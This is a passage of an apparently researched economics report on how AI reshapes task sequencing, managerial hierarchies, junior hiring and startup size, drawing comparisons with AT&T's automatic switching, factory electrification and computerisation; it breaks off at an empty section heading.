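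The occupation results also depend on an order generated by a language model. The researchers tested the model by giving it shuffled steps from 345 APQC processes. It put 70% of neighbouring pairs in the documented order, against 50% for guessing, and reproduced the full sequence for 24% of processes. It did about as well on records of how organisations had handled some 216,000 actual cases, including traffic fines and hospital treatment for sepsis. Its accuracy varied widely, though, and for one university's domestic travel claims it was no better than guessing, partly because it put "Request Payment" first when that was almost the last step. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real pattern, but a tendency to place similar tasks together could create a false one. That tendency can't explain the APQC runs, because people recorded that order. Many occupations also have no single sequence.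 A public relations specialist, for example, may do a dozen unrelated things in a day.

Evidence that scattered steps reduce AI use is weaker. In the February version of their paper, Demirer and colleagues reported that occupations with more scattered exposed steps did a substantially lower share of their work with AI. In the October version, the effect in occupations is between 0.01 and 0.09 standard deviations and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the APQC processes, a one-standard-deviation increase in fragmentation goes with a fall of 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations in the share of steps done with AI, given the same level of exposure.

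Demirer and colleagues argue that the effect appears where the order of steps is measured properly. That is plausible, but the size of the APQC result depends on how similar two descriptions must be before one is given the other's rating. Different cut-offs gave estimates from about −0.1 to −0.6, all negative. A firm could test the idea more directly by having some teams do the AI-suitable steps together while others kept the old order, then comparing how much of the work each group gave to AI.

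## How hierarchies change: managers, junior staff and firms built around AI

When AI takes over part of a team's work, it can change how many people one manager supervises and how many juniors the firm needs. Economists often study this with a model in which workers handle common problems and pass the exceptions to someone who knows more. Luis Garicano introduced the model in 2000, and he and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg later extended it to people who know different amounts.

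### How many people one manager can serve

A simple version appears in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025). Each worker takes on one problem per period, and problems vary in difficulty. A person's knowledge, *z*, is the share of problems they can solve alone. A solved problem produces one unit of output and an unsolved one produces nothing. A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver, a more knowledgeable person who spends all their time helping others. Each question takes a fraction *h* of the solver's period, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore serve *n* workers, where

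*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

Suppose workers can solve 60% of problems, and answering a question takes the solver a quarter of a period. Ten workers with one problem each then ask four questions, which fill the solver's time. If the solver can handle 90% of problems, the team produces 9 units, while the same eleven people working alone would produce 6.9. Output per worker is 0.9 however little the workers know, because every problem they can't solve reaches the solver. Their knowledge affects only how many of them one solver can serve. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

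An AI assistant that answered half of the workers' questions would let the solver serve twenty workers instead of ten. But the assistant would probably answer the easier half. If the remaining questions took twice as long, the solver could still serve only ten workers.

### AI as a worker and as an adviser

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge. In their main case the agents are autonomous, so they can solve problems themselves as well as advise people. Because computing power is plentiful compared with human time, some agents work alone, and competition makes the rent for any agent equal to what it would produce alone. An agent that can solve 42.5% of problems therefore rents for 0.425 units of output.

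The effects depend on whether the AI knows about as much as the people who were workers before AI ("basic" AI) or the people who were solvers ("advanced" AI). The table shows pay calculated from the paper's equations. As in the paper's illustrations, people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each question takes half of the solver's period.

| Person's knowledge | Role before AI | Pay before AI | Pay with basic AI (solves 42.5%) | Pay with advanced AI (solves 85%) |
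|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worker | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 0.425 | Worker | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 0.85 | Solver | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 1 | Solver | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Before AI, the most knowledgeable person supervises about 8.5 workers, who each earn 0.81. With basic AI, that person supervises only 3.5 agents, because the agents need help more often, but earns more because each agent costs about half as much as a worker did. The least knowledgeable worker is worse off because the best solvers now supervise AI, and that worker's new solver handles only 53% of problems, down from 76%. Some of the better workers become solvers.

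Advanced AI moves people the other way, sending those who were only just good enough to be solvers back to routine work. It also gives the least knowledgeable workers a cheap and capable adviser, so their pay rises. Whatever the AI's level of knowledge, people at exactly that level lose and the most knowledgeable people gain.

If AI can only advise, because of its own limits or because of regulation, the least knowledgeable workers gain the most. They get help without competing with AI for routine work, while experts lose the chance to supervise cheap AI workers. Total output is lower than with autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs use this difference between advisory and autonomous AI to explain why AI assistants often help novices most in experiments, while other studies find that AI replaces less skilled workers.

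In an earlier version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs (2024) also worked out that basic AI leads to smaller, less productive firms in which workers solve fewer problems themselves, while advanced AI has the opposite effects. A firm could therefore have good reason to reorganise its hierarchy for basic AI and then reverse the changes a few years later, when AI became advanced.

The main model has no unemployment because there are always more problems than people and AI agents can take on. Garicano (2025) drops this assumption in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. If autonomous AI can take on every available problem and has capacity to spare, everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job. Firms can prevent this by creating new work for AI, but turning a vague need into a task that AI can attempt costs money because somebody has to specify the task, supply the data and check the result.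 If AI solves 60% of such tasks, creating one is worthwhile only if it costs less than 60% of the value of a solved problem.

### Why junior hiring can collapse and recover

Ide and Talamàs give each person a fixed amount of knowledge, so nobody in their model learns on the job. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, instead assume that juniors become seniors by doing the work. Seniors complete more tasks than juniors, and some of each group leave every period. The number of seniors stays constant only if newly qualified juniors replace the seniors who leave, so in the long run

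juniors per senior = *d*ₕ / (*q* × (1 − *d*ₗ))

where *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ are the shares of seniors and juniors who leave, and *q* is a junior's chance of qualifying in each period. If 20% of each group leave every year and a junior has a 12.5% chance of qualifying, the firm needs two juniors per senior. Productivity doesn't appear in the formula. AI that makes people more productive changes the size of the firm but not, eventually, its shape.

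Employment may not move smoothly to that result. Suppose a firm has 400 tasks a year, and each senior completes two and each junior one. It employs 100 seniors and 200 juniors. AI then makes everyone 25% more productive, which will eventually reduce the firm to 80 seniors and 160 juniors. But in the first year it still has 100 seniors, who now complete 250 tasks, so it needs only 120 juniors. Junior employment has fallen by 40% and senior employment hasn't changed, although AI helped both groups equally. Anyone looking at that year's data would probably conclude that AI replaces juniors and not seniors. Junior numbers then climb back to 160 as the surplus of seniors shrinks.

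If AI instead doubles a junior's chance of qualifying to 25%, the firm ends up with 133 juniors and 133 seniors. If juniors learn even faster, seniors outnumber them and the pyramid becomes what consultants call a diamond. Only a change in how quickly juniors qualify alters the firm's shape permanently.

Large shocks can also make junior hiring swing. In one of Friebel and colleagues' simulations, AI raises seniors' productivity by about 70% and barely changes juniors'. A firm with 41 seniors and 43 juniors then needs almost no juniors in the first period, 40 in the next and 26 in the one after. Juniors who enter the job market during the freeze miss their chance to learn, and those who enter next benefit from the shortage of seniors. But half the simulated juniors leave each period, so a period must represent several years in most professions. With the yearly rates in the 400-task example,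 junior numbers would swing like this only if seniors were more than eight times as productive as juniors.

The basic model fixes the number of tasks, so it leaves out the extra sales that could save jobs when prices fall. Friebel and colleagues also assume that AI speeds up learning. If software takes over the work that juniors learn from, they may qualify more slowly. If their chance of qualifying fell from 12.5% to 10%, the firm would need 2.5 juniors per senior, even though it would have less work for them.

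### What employers asked for after ChatGPT

Evidence from established firms is mostly about whom they try to hire. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study in *Management Science*, used job advertisements from 1,820 listed American companies between December 2021 and November 2023, a year either side of ChatGPT's release. The study identified 657 skills related to organising work, such as scheduling or performance review. It compared 966 firms in industries more exposed to language models with the other 854, and estimated how much more the number of advertisements asking for each type of skill had changed in the more exposed group.

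| Type of skill | Estimated change | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing and scheduling tasks | −23% | Yes |
| Monitoring performance | −23% | Yes |
| Coordination | −21% | Yes |
| Written communication | −21% | Yes |
| Solving unexpected operational problems | −19% | Yes |
| Real-time communication | −18% | Yes |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | No |
| Designing incentives | −14% | No |
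| Assigning people and resources to tasks | −9% | No |
| Recruiting and planning staff | +18% | No |

The researchers conclude that firms cut back selectively and kept the skills that depend most on human judgement, but the table supports only part of that. The estimate for resolving conflicts is about as large as those for the other skills but much less precise, so the data can't show that demand for it held up. The contrast with assigning people to tasks is more convincing.

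Interest rates also rose sharply during these two years, and some exposed industries may have cut hiring of every kind. The declines in coordination and task division remained after the researchers controlled for each firm's total number of job advertisements, so these two results are the most useful for a question about hierarchies. Some of the effects also grew after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, which is consistent with AI causing them.

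Exposed firms also advertised fewer managerial jobs relative to other jobs. This could mean that each manager was taking on more people, or that firms were slower to replace managers who left. The researchers treat their results as early signs of what firms expected from AI, since few companies could have reorganised within a year.

### Job cuts and job redesign at WPP

Large companies have announced many restructurings since then, but announcements often mix job cuts with changes to the work, and the two can be hard to tell apart, as at the advertising group WPP. *AI is rewriting the rules of job titles* (Grainger, 2026) reports that WPP used AI to map what its staff did each day and replaced 55,000 job titles with 600 standard roles that cover 85% of its workforce. WPP had roughly 100,000 employees, so the average would rise from about two people per title to about 140 per standard role.

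These figures come from Josh Bersin, who runs an HR research and advisory firm, rather than from WPP. The Josh Bersin Company's *How WPP, The World's Leading Ad Agency, Is Transforming Itself With AI* reports that WPP went from 60,000 job titles to fewer than 600, partly to prepare jobs for its AI platform. Mapping daily work is a sensible first step towards redesigning jobs, but the number of titles doesn't show how much the work changed, because a company can merge "account lead" with "senior account manager" without changing what either person does.

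WPP employed 104,000 people in mid-2025, down from 111,000 a year earlier, according to The Media Leader's *WPP cut 7,000 jobs over past year*. But the company described a 3.7% fall in staff numbers in the first half of 2025 as largely in line with its falling revenue, according to Storyboard18's *WPP slashes global workforce as revenue contracts*.

WPP's clearer reorganisation came in 2026, when chief executive Cindy Rose announced an 18-month plan to replace its holding company, which owned many separate agencies, with a single business in four units. Fortune's *WPP's sweeping restructure could save £500 million* (2026) puts the cost at £400 million, with savings of £500 million by 2028 and more job cuts expected. The plan changes who reports to whom, but it isn't purely a response to AI, since WPP was also losing revenue and had dropped out of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest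 listed companies. According to the HR news site HRKatha, the finance chief said most of the savings would come from spending less on staff, so the job cuts are part of the reorganisation.

Other companies have linked cuts to AI more directly. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* lists several, including the payments company Block, which cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said a much smaller team using AI tools could do more. Salesforce cut 4,000 customer support jobs, and Air Canada laid off middle managers while trying to streamline the business with digital and AI tools. Of the three, only Air Canada targeted a layer of the hierarchy. It isn't clear from headcounts alone who took over the remaining tasks, and executives have an obvious reason to blame layoffs on AI rather than weak sales.

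Completed redesigns are harder to find. *Here's what the AI-native org chart could look like* (Stoller, 2026) describes an organisation chart, proposed by Paul Cheek of MIT, that would show which people and AI agents can use which systems and spend from which budgets. Cheek had built a prototype but hadn't yet found a company that used such a chart.

### Firms that started with AI

New companies can choose a structure without dismantling an old one. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared each startup built around AI with other startups of the same age in the same industry, using workforce records to measure team size and seniority. Their sample consisted of companies from the accelerator Y Combinator and other American startups with venture capital, from 2020 to 2024.

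AI-native Y Combinator startups were 25% smaller than the others. Across AI-native firms, the shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower, the share of engineers was 13% higher, and the hierarchy was half a seniority level flatter. The entry-level gap is roughly four percentage points, according to HCAMag, which implies that these workers made up about 23% of staff at AI-native firms and 27% at the others. Burleigh (2026) reports in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men* that the share of senior employees was about 20% higher at AI-native firms than at other startups.

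How much smaller AI startups are depends heavily on the comparison. Without adjustment, the average AI startup from Y Combinator had 13 workers, almost 70% fewer than the 42 at the average non-AI startup. Most of that gap disappears once Kim and Koning allow for age and industry. In the broader sample of startups with venture capital, AI-native firms were only 12% smaller. Size may explain some of the flatter hierarchy, since a company with a dozen people needs few managers whether or not it uses AI.

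Founders also choose whether to build a company around AI, and those who do may differ in other ways. Their companies are concentrated in Silicon Valley, and their employees are more likely to be men, to have advanced degrees and to come from prestigious employers. Experienced engineers from well-known companies might work in small, flat teams even without AI. AI-native firms had valuations similar to those of other startups, from which Kim and Koning infer that they create more value per employee. But valuations reflect investors' expectations, and many investors have been eager to own AI companies.

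Kim and Koning describe their findings as correlations. They also point out that smaller firms needn't mean fewer jobs overall. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) find that industries more exposed to generative AI gained enough new startups for total employment to grow. A field experiment described in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, is a better test of how AI affects a startup's performance.

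A startup's headcount seems to depend more on what it sells than on the tools its staff use. AI-native firms named tools such as Cursor, an AI code editor, in their job advertisements about 2.6 times as often as other startups, but naming these tools didn't predict a smaller workforce. Companies that built AI into their products employed about 10 fewer people than similar firms. In industries such as healthcare and media, where startups used to need many people to deliver a service, AI-native firms had about 30% of the usual headcount. FazeShift, for example, sells software that handles invoicing and collections, and its team of ten does work that would normally need a much larger staff.

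Job advertisements are a crude measure of tool use, since a company can use Cursor without mentioning it. But if the result holds, an established company that gives its staff the same tools shouldn't expect to end up with the same structure. To get that structure, it would have to change what it sells, which is a much larger reorganisation than changing who does which task.

Startups also have the advantage of being able to hire seniors who learned their work elsewhere, which not every employer can do. In the basic model by Friebel and colleagues, some firms can employ only seniors and others only juniors, as long as the economy as a whole trains enough people. AI-native startups may depend on larger companies to train their seniors. If so, other firms couldn't all copy the startups' staffing for long unless juniors learned faster.

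## How long reorganisation took after earlier technologies

Few established companies have finished reorganising around AI, so most evidence on how long reorganisation takes comes from older technologies. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began replacing its operators with automatic switches 30 years after the switch was invented, and took another 59 years to finish. American factories took more than forty years to move from steam engines to electric motors. A good part of both delays arose because the new machine was worse than the old method, cost too much or wasn't available where firms operated, though economists often cite the delays as evidence that organisations change slowly.

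### Why AT&T took until 1978

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, and customers controlled later versions with a dial on their telephones. AT&T's first dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, switched over in June 1978.

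Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to explain AT&T's delay in adopting automatic telephone switches. AT&T is a useful case because the usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply. It had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s.

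Besides connecting calls, telephone operators timed each one and wrote the ticket that the company used to bill the customer. They also looked up numbers, dealt with wrong numbers and helped in emergencies. Their wages were the main cost that grew with the number of calls, and the prices that regulators approved depended on the company's costs. Customers' telephones had no dials, so callers in large cities asked the operator for an exchange by name and then gave four digits.

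To introduce automatic switching, AT&T had to replace handsets, renumber customers and print new directories. Exchanges had to rewire or even move to new buildings, find other ways to time calls and handle emergencies, and hire people to maintain the machines. They also needed temporary operators for the months before the change. Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented doing the operator's work. AT&T put letters beside the numbers on the dial so that people could enter the start of an exchange's name, a small invention that may have been indispensable.

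Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why a firm might not automate a task like call switching on its own. The firm carries out several activities, such as billing and directory service, and each needs a task of its own plus call switching. A unit of any activity costs 1, minus *α*/2 for each of its two tasks that a machine does, minus *β* if both tasks use the same technology. If *α* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.3, doing both tasks by hand costs 0.7. Automating only the switching raises the cost to 0.8, because the machine saves 0.2 but the firm loses the 0.3 it saved by using the same technology for both tasks. Automating both tasks cuts the cost to 0.3, before paying for the machines. Automating the switching alone never pays if *β* is more than half of *α*. Feigenbaum and Gross don't estimate *β*, so the model shows how ties between tasks could have delayed AT&T, but not by how long.

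Automatic switches were also not good enough at first. Trials in the early 1900s produced no material savings and no better service than operators gave, and the switches took about another decade to match operators on speed and errors. AT&T recommended them for large cities in 1917, two years before the Norfolk installation. But some of AT&T's smaller competitors were already using Strowger's system by 1904, when AT&T's engineers inspected their exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and other cities. Automatic switches were therefore in commercial use at least 15 years before AT&T installed one. Part of that delay was probably due to how much AT&T had built around its operators, but the company's records don't allow a precise estimate of that part.

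### What changed when a city switched

Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when cities switched to dial telephones. They combined these dates with census records from 1910 to 1940 and compared telephone employment in cities that had switched with employment in cities that hadn't yet. The table covers cities of up to 100,000 people, most of which had a single exchange and switched all at once. The percentages are calculated from the paper's estimates.

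| Telephone workers in the city | Change after the switch |
|---|---|
| Operators | −36% |
| Operators aged 16 to 25 | −41% |
| Operators aged 26 and over | −28% |
| Female clerks | +11% |
| Electricians | −10% |
| Electrical engineers | +14% |
| Mechanics | +7% |
| Managers | +9% |
| All telephone workers | −23% |

The paper's text gives larger falls, of nearly 50% for operators and 30% for all workers, but its estimates convert to the figures above. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators. The machines handled only local calls at first, so operators still connected long-distance calls and answered enquiries. This work was harder, and exchanges gave more of it to older women.

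Automation also cut the number of workers per manager by about 13, compared with an average of 22. One supervisor could watch a row of operators doing the same thing, but not a mixture of clerks, mechanics and engineers. Managers also have fewer workers in Ide and Talamàs's model when basic AI takes over routine work, though for a different reason.

The young women whom AT&T no longer hired seem to have found work with other employers. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) conclude in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* that local economies could adjust to such a shock relatively quickly. AT&T made the switch in different years in different cities, which probably helped.

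### Why small exchanges waited

By 1940, when 60% of AT&T's telephones had dials, the company had a standard sequence for converting an exchange. It installed equipment, distributed handsets and directories, trained customers and then connected the wires, often in a single night. AT&T still took another 38 years to finish converting its exchanges.

Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of this later delay to the size of the remaining exchanges. A network of *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 subscribers has 90 times as many subscribers as a town with 500 but about 8,000 times as many possible connections. If the cost of manual service rises with the number of possible connections, so does the saving from automation, and a small town has little reason to buy the equipment.

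The dates fit this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least one dial exchange, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. AT&T had worried about running out of young women to hire, but cities where more young women already worked didn't switch any earlier. The Depression and a wartime shortage of copper also slowed installation, but only for a few years.

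The formula probably exaggerates the difficulty of running a larger network, because operators connect actual calls rather than possible ones. The American telephone industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.0 in 1917, so it became more efficient as it grew, even though most switching was still manual. However, the number of women per million calls, most of them operators, rose from 7.8 to 8.4 between 1917 and 1922. That fits AT&T's complaint that its switchboards were reaching their limits, at least in large cities.

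AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so it may have had little reason to hurry. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that regulators let the company earn a return on its equipment, which gave it a reason to buy machines. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to convert and Australia from 1912 to 1991. Slow conversion was not peculiar to American regulation, then, but state monopolies ran both networks, so these comparisons can't show how fast competing firms would have converted. Still, AT&T could have reorganised a small exchange decades earlier if it had wanted to. Organisational obstacles therefore explain some of the first 30 years and probably little of the next 59.

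### Electric motors and factory layouts

A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned metal shafts running along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows along the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and one breakdown could stop a whole room.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, at first only putting a motor where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. In the 1890s, some new factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the direct saving was less than 1% of those costs.

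Larger gains came when manufacturers put a motor on every machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and stop one machine without stopping others. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These were manufacturers' own estimates, and the manufacturers who spoke at engineering meetings were probably pleased with the results.

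A factory that gave each machine its own motor needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as one that used a single motor for each group of machines, because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. Engineers were still defending group motors in 1926. Electric motors made up less than 5% of factories' capacity to drive machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

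The economist Paul David made this history famous in 1990. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay written after his death, he used it to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) restated the argument. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

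David and Wright attribute the slow start largely to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. The investment boom of the 1920s then let firms build new ones around electricity. Electricity also became much cheaper after 1914–17, as regional power companies grew. At about the same time, the end of mass immigration from Europe helped to raise wages, which gave manufacturers more reason to save labour. These causes are hard to separate in national figures.

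### Testing the electricity story

If redesigning factories was the main obstacle, the gains should have come slowly even in places with cheap electricity. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, could check this because electricity was hard to transmit over long distances, so factories near hydroelectric plants got it earlier and more cheaply. Using census data on large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, they compared industries within each county that had needed a lot of power before electrification with those that had needed little.

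By 1900, productivity near hydroelectric plants had grown about 4% more in power-intensive industries than in others. The gap reached about 11% by 1920 and stayed roughly the same until 1940. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, the gains didn't appear until 1930, close to David's timing. They conclude that the main obstacle was expensive or unavailable electricity rather than the need to reorganise.

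Industries near hydropower reorganised within ten years of electricity's arrival. They used more capital per worker, employed people in a wider range of occupations, and had fewer craftsmen and more low-skilled workers. So reorganisation may have been necessary for the gains without causing much delay. The data are by industry and county, not by factory, so we can't tell whether old factories adapted quickly or new ones replaced them.

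The share of North Carolina's cotton mills that used electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) compares each mill before and after electrification with mills that hadn't changed over the same years. Output per worker rose by about 10%. Only a small part of this came from extra machines and power, since output relative to labour, machinery and power together rose by 9%. The mills didn't employ more people, run more night shifts or make noticeably better cloth.

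Damron infers that the gain came from rearranging the machines. This is plausible, but the records don't describe factory layouts, so he relies on eliminating other explanations. He also finds that mills running entirely on electricity were much more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water. But better-managed mills may have been more likely to electrify fully, and the comparison doesn't follow the same mills over time.

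In other industries, electrified factories produced over 30% more per worker than those without electricity. The difference was smaller among 1,140 factories that Damron could follow from 1915 to 1920. He takes this to mean that established factories couldn't get the full benefit without a redesign or a new building. But the 30% figure may also be too high, because factories that chose electricity could already have been more productive.

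In the cotton mills, pay rose by about 4.5% for the best-paid men and 3.5% for the best-paid women but didn't change for the lowest-paid of either sex. Damron suggests that better layouts reduced the need to carry materials.

Damron's evidence supports both explanations of the delay. Factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity, as Fiszbein and colleagues would expect. Mills that had used steam were more likely to switch than mills with water power, which fits David's point about old equipment. Corporations also switched more often than partnerships or individual owners, mainly because they had invested more capital. Most factory owners were probably waiting for cheap power, money or the end of their old equipment's useful life. Once all three were in place, managers seem to have worked out new layouts within about a decade.

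### Computers in large firms

By the late 1980s, large firms could buy as many computers as they could afford, so computers show more clearly the delay caused by reorganisation itself. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied large American firms in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor* and found that computers, reorganised work and new products or services raised productivity more in combination than separately. The reorganised firms let workers and teams make more decisions and employed more skilled people. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt write, in a passage quoted by Feigenbaum and Gross, that firms "go through a process of organizational redesign" rather than simply plugging in computers.

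A study of this kind can't easily show which came first, since well-run firms may buy computers and also organise themselves better. In *Computing Productivity*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003) instead compared changes in computer use with changes in productivity over different lengths of time, at 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over one year, the productivity gain was about what an investor would expect from the computers' cost. Over five to seven years, it was up to five times as large.

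They interpret the larger gains over longer periods as the return on complementary investment, meaning the redesign, training and software that firms add after buying the machines. Errors in the computer data could explain some of the difference, because they distort short comparisons more than long ones. The data also cover only seven years, so gains could have kept growing after that. Still, five to seven years is much shorter than the delays in telephones or factories, and it is the best available estimate of how long established firms take to get the full benefit of a purchase.

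When the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from branches to central offices. A government report in 1964 concluded that the agency had needed to review its entire organisation. Shops that introduced barcode scanners in the 1970s similarly needed new inventory software and staff training. They also needed suppliers willing to print the codes, which even a well-run shop couldn't arrange alone.

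### French cotton mills and the exit of weak firms

An industry can also reorganise without its existing firms changing much, if better organised firms replace them. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) studies this in French cotton spinning. Spinners worked at home until machines moved the work into factories in the late eighteenth century. Factory owners had little experience of laying out a factory, keeping the machines supplied or managing many workers, so they learned by trial and error.

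Records of individual plants show that mills' productivity in the early 1800s was low on average and varied enormously. It rose rapidly over the following decades, mainly because the least productive mills disappeared. New mills copied methods that had worked elsewhere. Metalworking and paper making also adopted new technology in this period, but people in those industries already worked in plants, and productivity rose across strong and weak plants alike.

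Suppose half the mills in an industry produce 50 units per worker and the other half produce 100. The average is 75. If the weaker half close and new mills as good as the better half replace them, the average rises to 100, although no mill has improved. In this kind of reorganisation, workers at the closed mills lose their jobs rather than having them rearranged by a manager.

French spinning had so many weak mills because firms had to learn how to organise a factory, but how quickly those mills closed also depended on how much competition they faced. AT&T faced little competition, so it had to change its own exchanges one at a time.

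### Hybrid corn and the length of the lags

Some important technologies spread quickly because they fitted into work that people already did. Hybrid corn gave higher yields, and farmers could plant it much as they had planted ordinary corn. In Iowa, its share of corn land rose from about a tenth to about nine-tenths in roughly four years in the late 1930s. Griliches (1957) found that it spread later in the South, mainly because seed companies took longer to develop varieties that suited conditions there. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite vaccines and antibiotics, which changed public health within a couple of decades without much change to how doctors worked.

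| Technology | Date usable | Date widespread | What had to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic telephone switching, United States | Invented 1889; as good as operators by about 1917 | 60% of AT&T's telephones by 1940, all by 1978 | Handsets, numbers, billing, staffing, customers' habits |
| Electric motors in American factories | 1880s | Over half of capacity by about 1920, 78% by 1929 | Power supply, machine layout, often the building |
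| Computers in American firms | 1950s | 1990s | Workflows, decision-making, skills, software |
| Mechanised cotton spinning, France | Late 1700s | First half of the 1800s | Work moved from homes to factories |
| Hybrid corn, Iowa | Early 1930s | About 1940 | The seed that farmers bought each year |

The length of each lag depends on when the count starts and ends. AT&T's delay is 89 years counted from Strowger's invention, but about 20 counted from when the machines matched operators to when half of its customers had dials. Computers took decades to reach most offices, but firms that bought them saw much of the return within seven years.

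The dates also describe whole industries, which change more slowly than the firms in them. North Carolina's mills took 21 years to go from 5% to 83% electrified, but a single mill could install motors far faster. The 21 years mostly reflect differences in when owners decided to start.

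## What slows reorganisation around AI today

The owners of North Carolina's cotton mills had to buy motors before they could rearrange their machines. A firm that wants to use generative AI needs little more than a subscription, and many large companies have adopted it quickly. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, analysed OpenAI's records of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for organisations. The amount of text the product generated grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew nearly fourfold at firms that already had the product in June 2025, so about half of the increase came from existing customers.

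Employees can use AI more without their firms reorganising. They used ChatGPT for writing, research, data analysis, legal work and much else, and early-career staff sent many more messages than senior colleagues. This is consistent with people speeding up their own tasks in unchanged jobs, though the records cover messages rather than job descriptions. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their workflows.

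### Finding out where AI helps

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) tested whether firms gain little from AI because they don't know where to use it, which they call the mapping problem. Their field experiment included 515 startups in an online programme run by the business school INSEAD. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits and AI tools and three hours of technical training a week, according to Buteau's summary of the experiment, *AI Adoption Fails When Firms Cannot Map It to Work*. The researchers randomly chose 255 startups to spend another hour a week on case studies of companies that had reorganised around AI, such as Gamma, where a single product manager could release new features without an engineering team. The other 260 spent that hour on standard topics such as customer profiles.

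| Outcome after about ten weeks | Startups that studied reorganised firms, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more (2.7 extra uses) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

Both groups used AI about equally for writing and research. The extra uses were mainly in product development and strategy, where a firm has to rearrange work to benefit. Since both groups had the same tools and technical training, the experiment is good evidence that not knowing where to use AI was holding these startups back.

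The size of the gain is less certain. Revenue rose most at the top 10% of firms, and only about a third of the startups had any revenue at the beginning. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes one startup that went from nothing to $40,000 during the programme, and a few firms like that can raise the average a lot. Founders also reported their own uses of AI, and those the programme had urged to look for uses may have been more likely to count them. Buteau reports an estimate that each extra use raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over 2.7 uses, that gives almost exactly the 1.9-fold difference, because the method attributes the whole gain to the number of uses. But the case studies may also have helped founders choose better products.

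The results for labour and capital describe founders' plans. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the outline the researchers registered as the programme began, defined demand for labour by the skills founders expected to recruit and demand for capital by the investment they expected to raise. Unchanged hiring plans alongside nearly doubled revenue would mean fewer new jobs per dollar of sales, but ten weeks is too short to tell whether that would last.

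These startups could also act on a good idea at once, while an established firm has to change jobs that people already hold. But established firms do have trouble finding uses for AI. In a 2021 Census Bureau survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, 28% of American plant managers said that difficulty identifying uses had prevented or delayed their adoption of AI, and 43% cited cost (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*).

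If ignorance is the main obstacle, it should shrink fairly quickly, because an hour a week of case studies from other firms was enough to make a difference to startups. The startups that saw them did more product building and financial modelling, but no more customer interviews or investor meetings, which depend on other people's time.

### Changes that colleagues have to agree to

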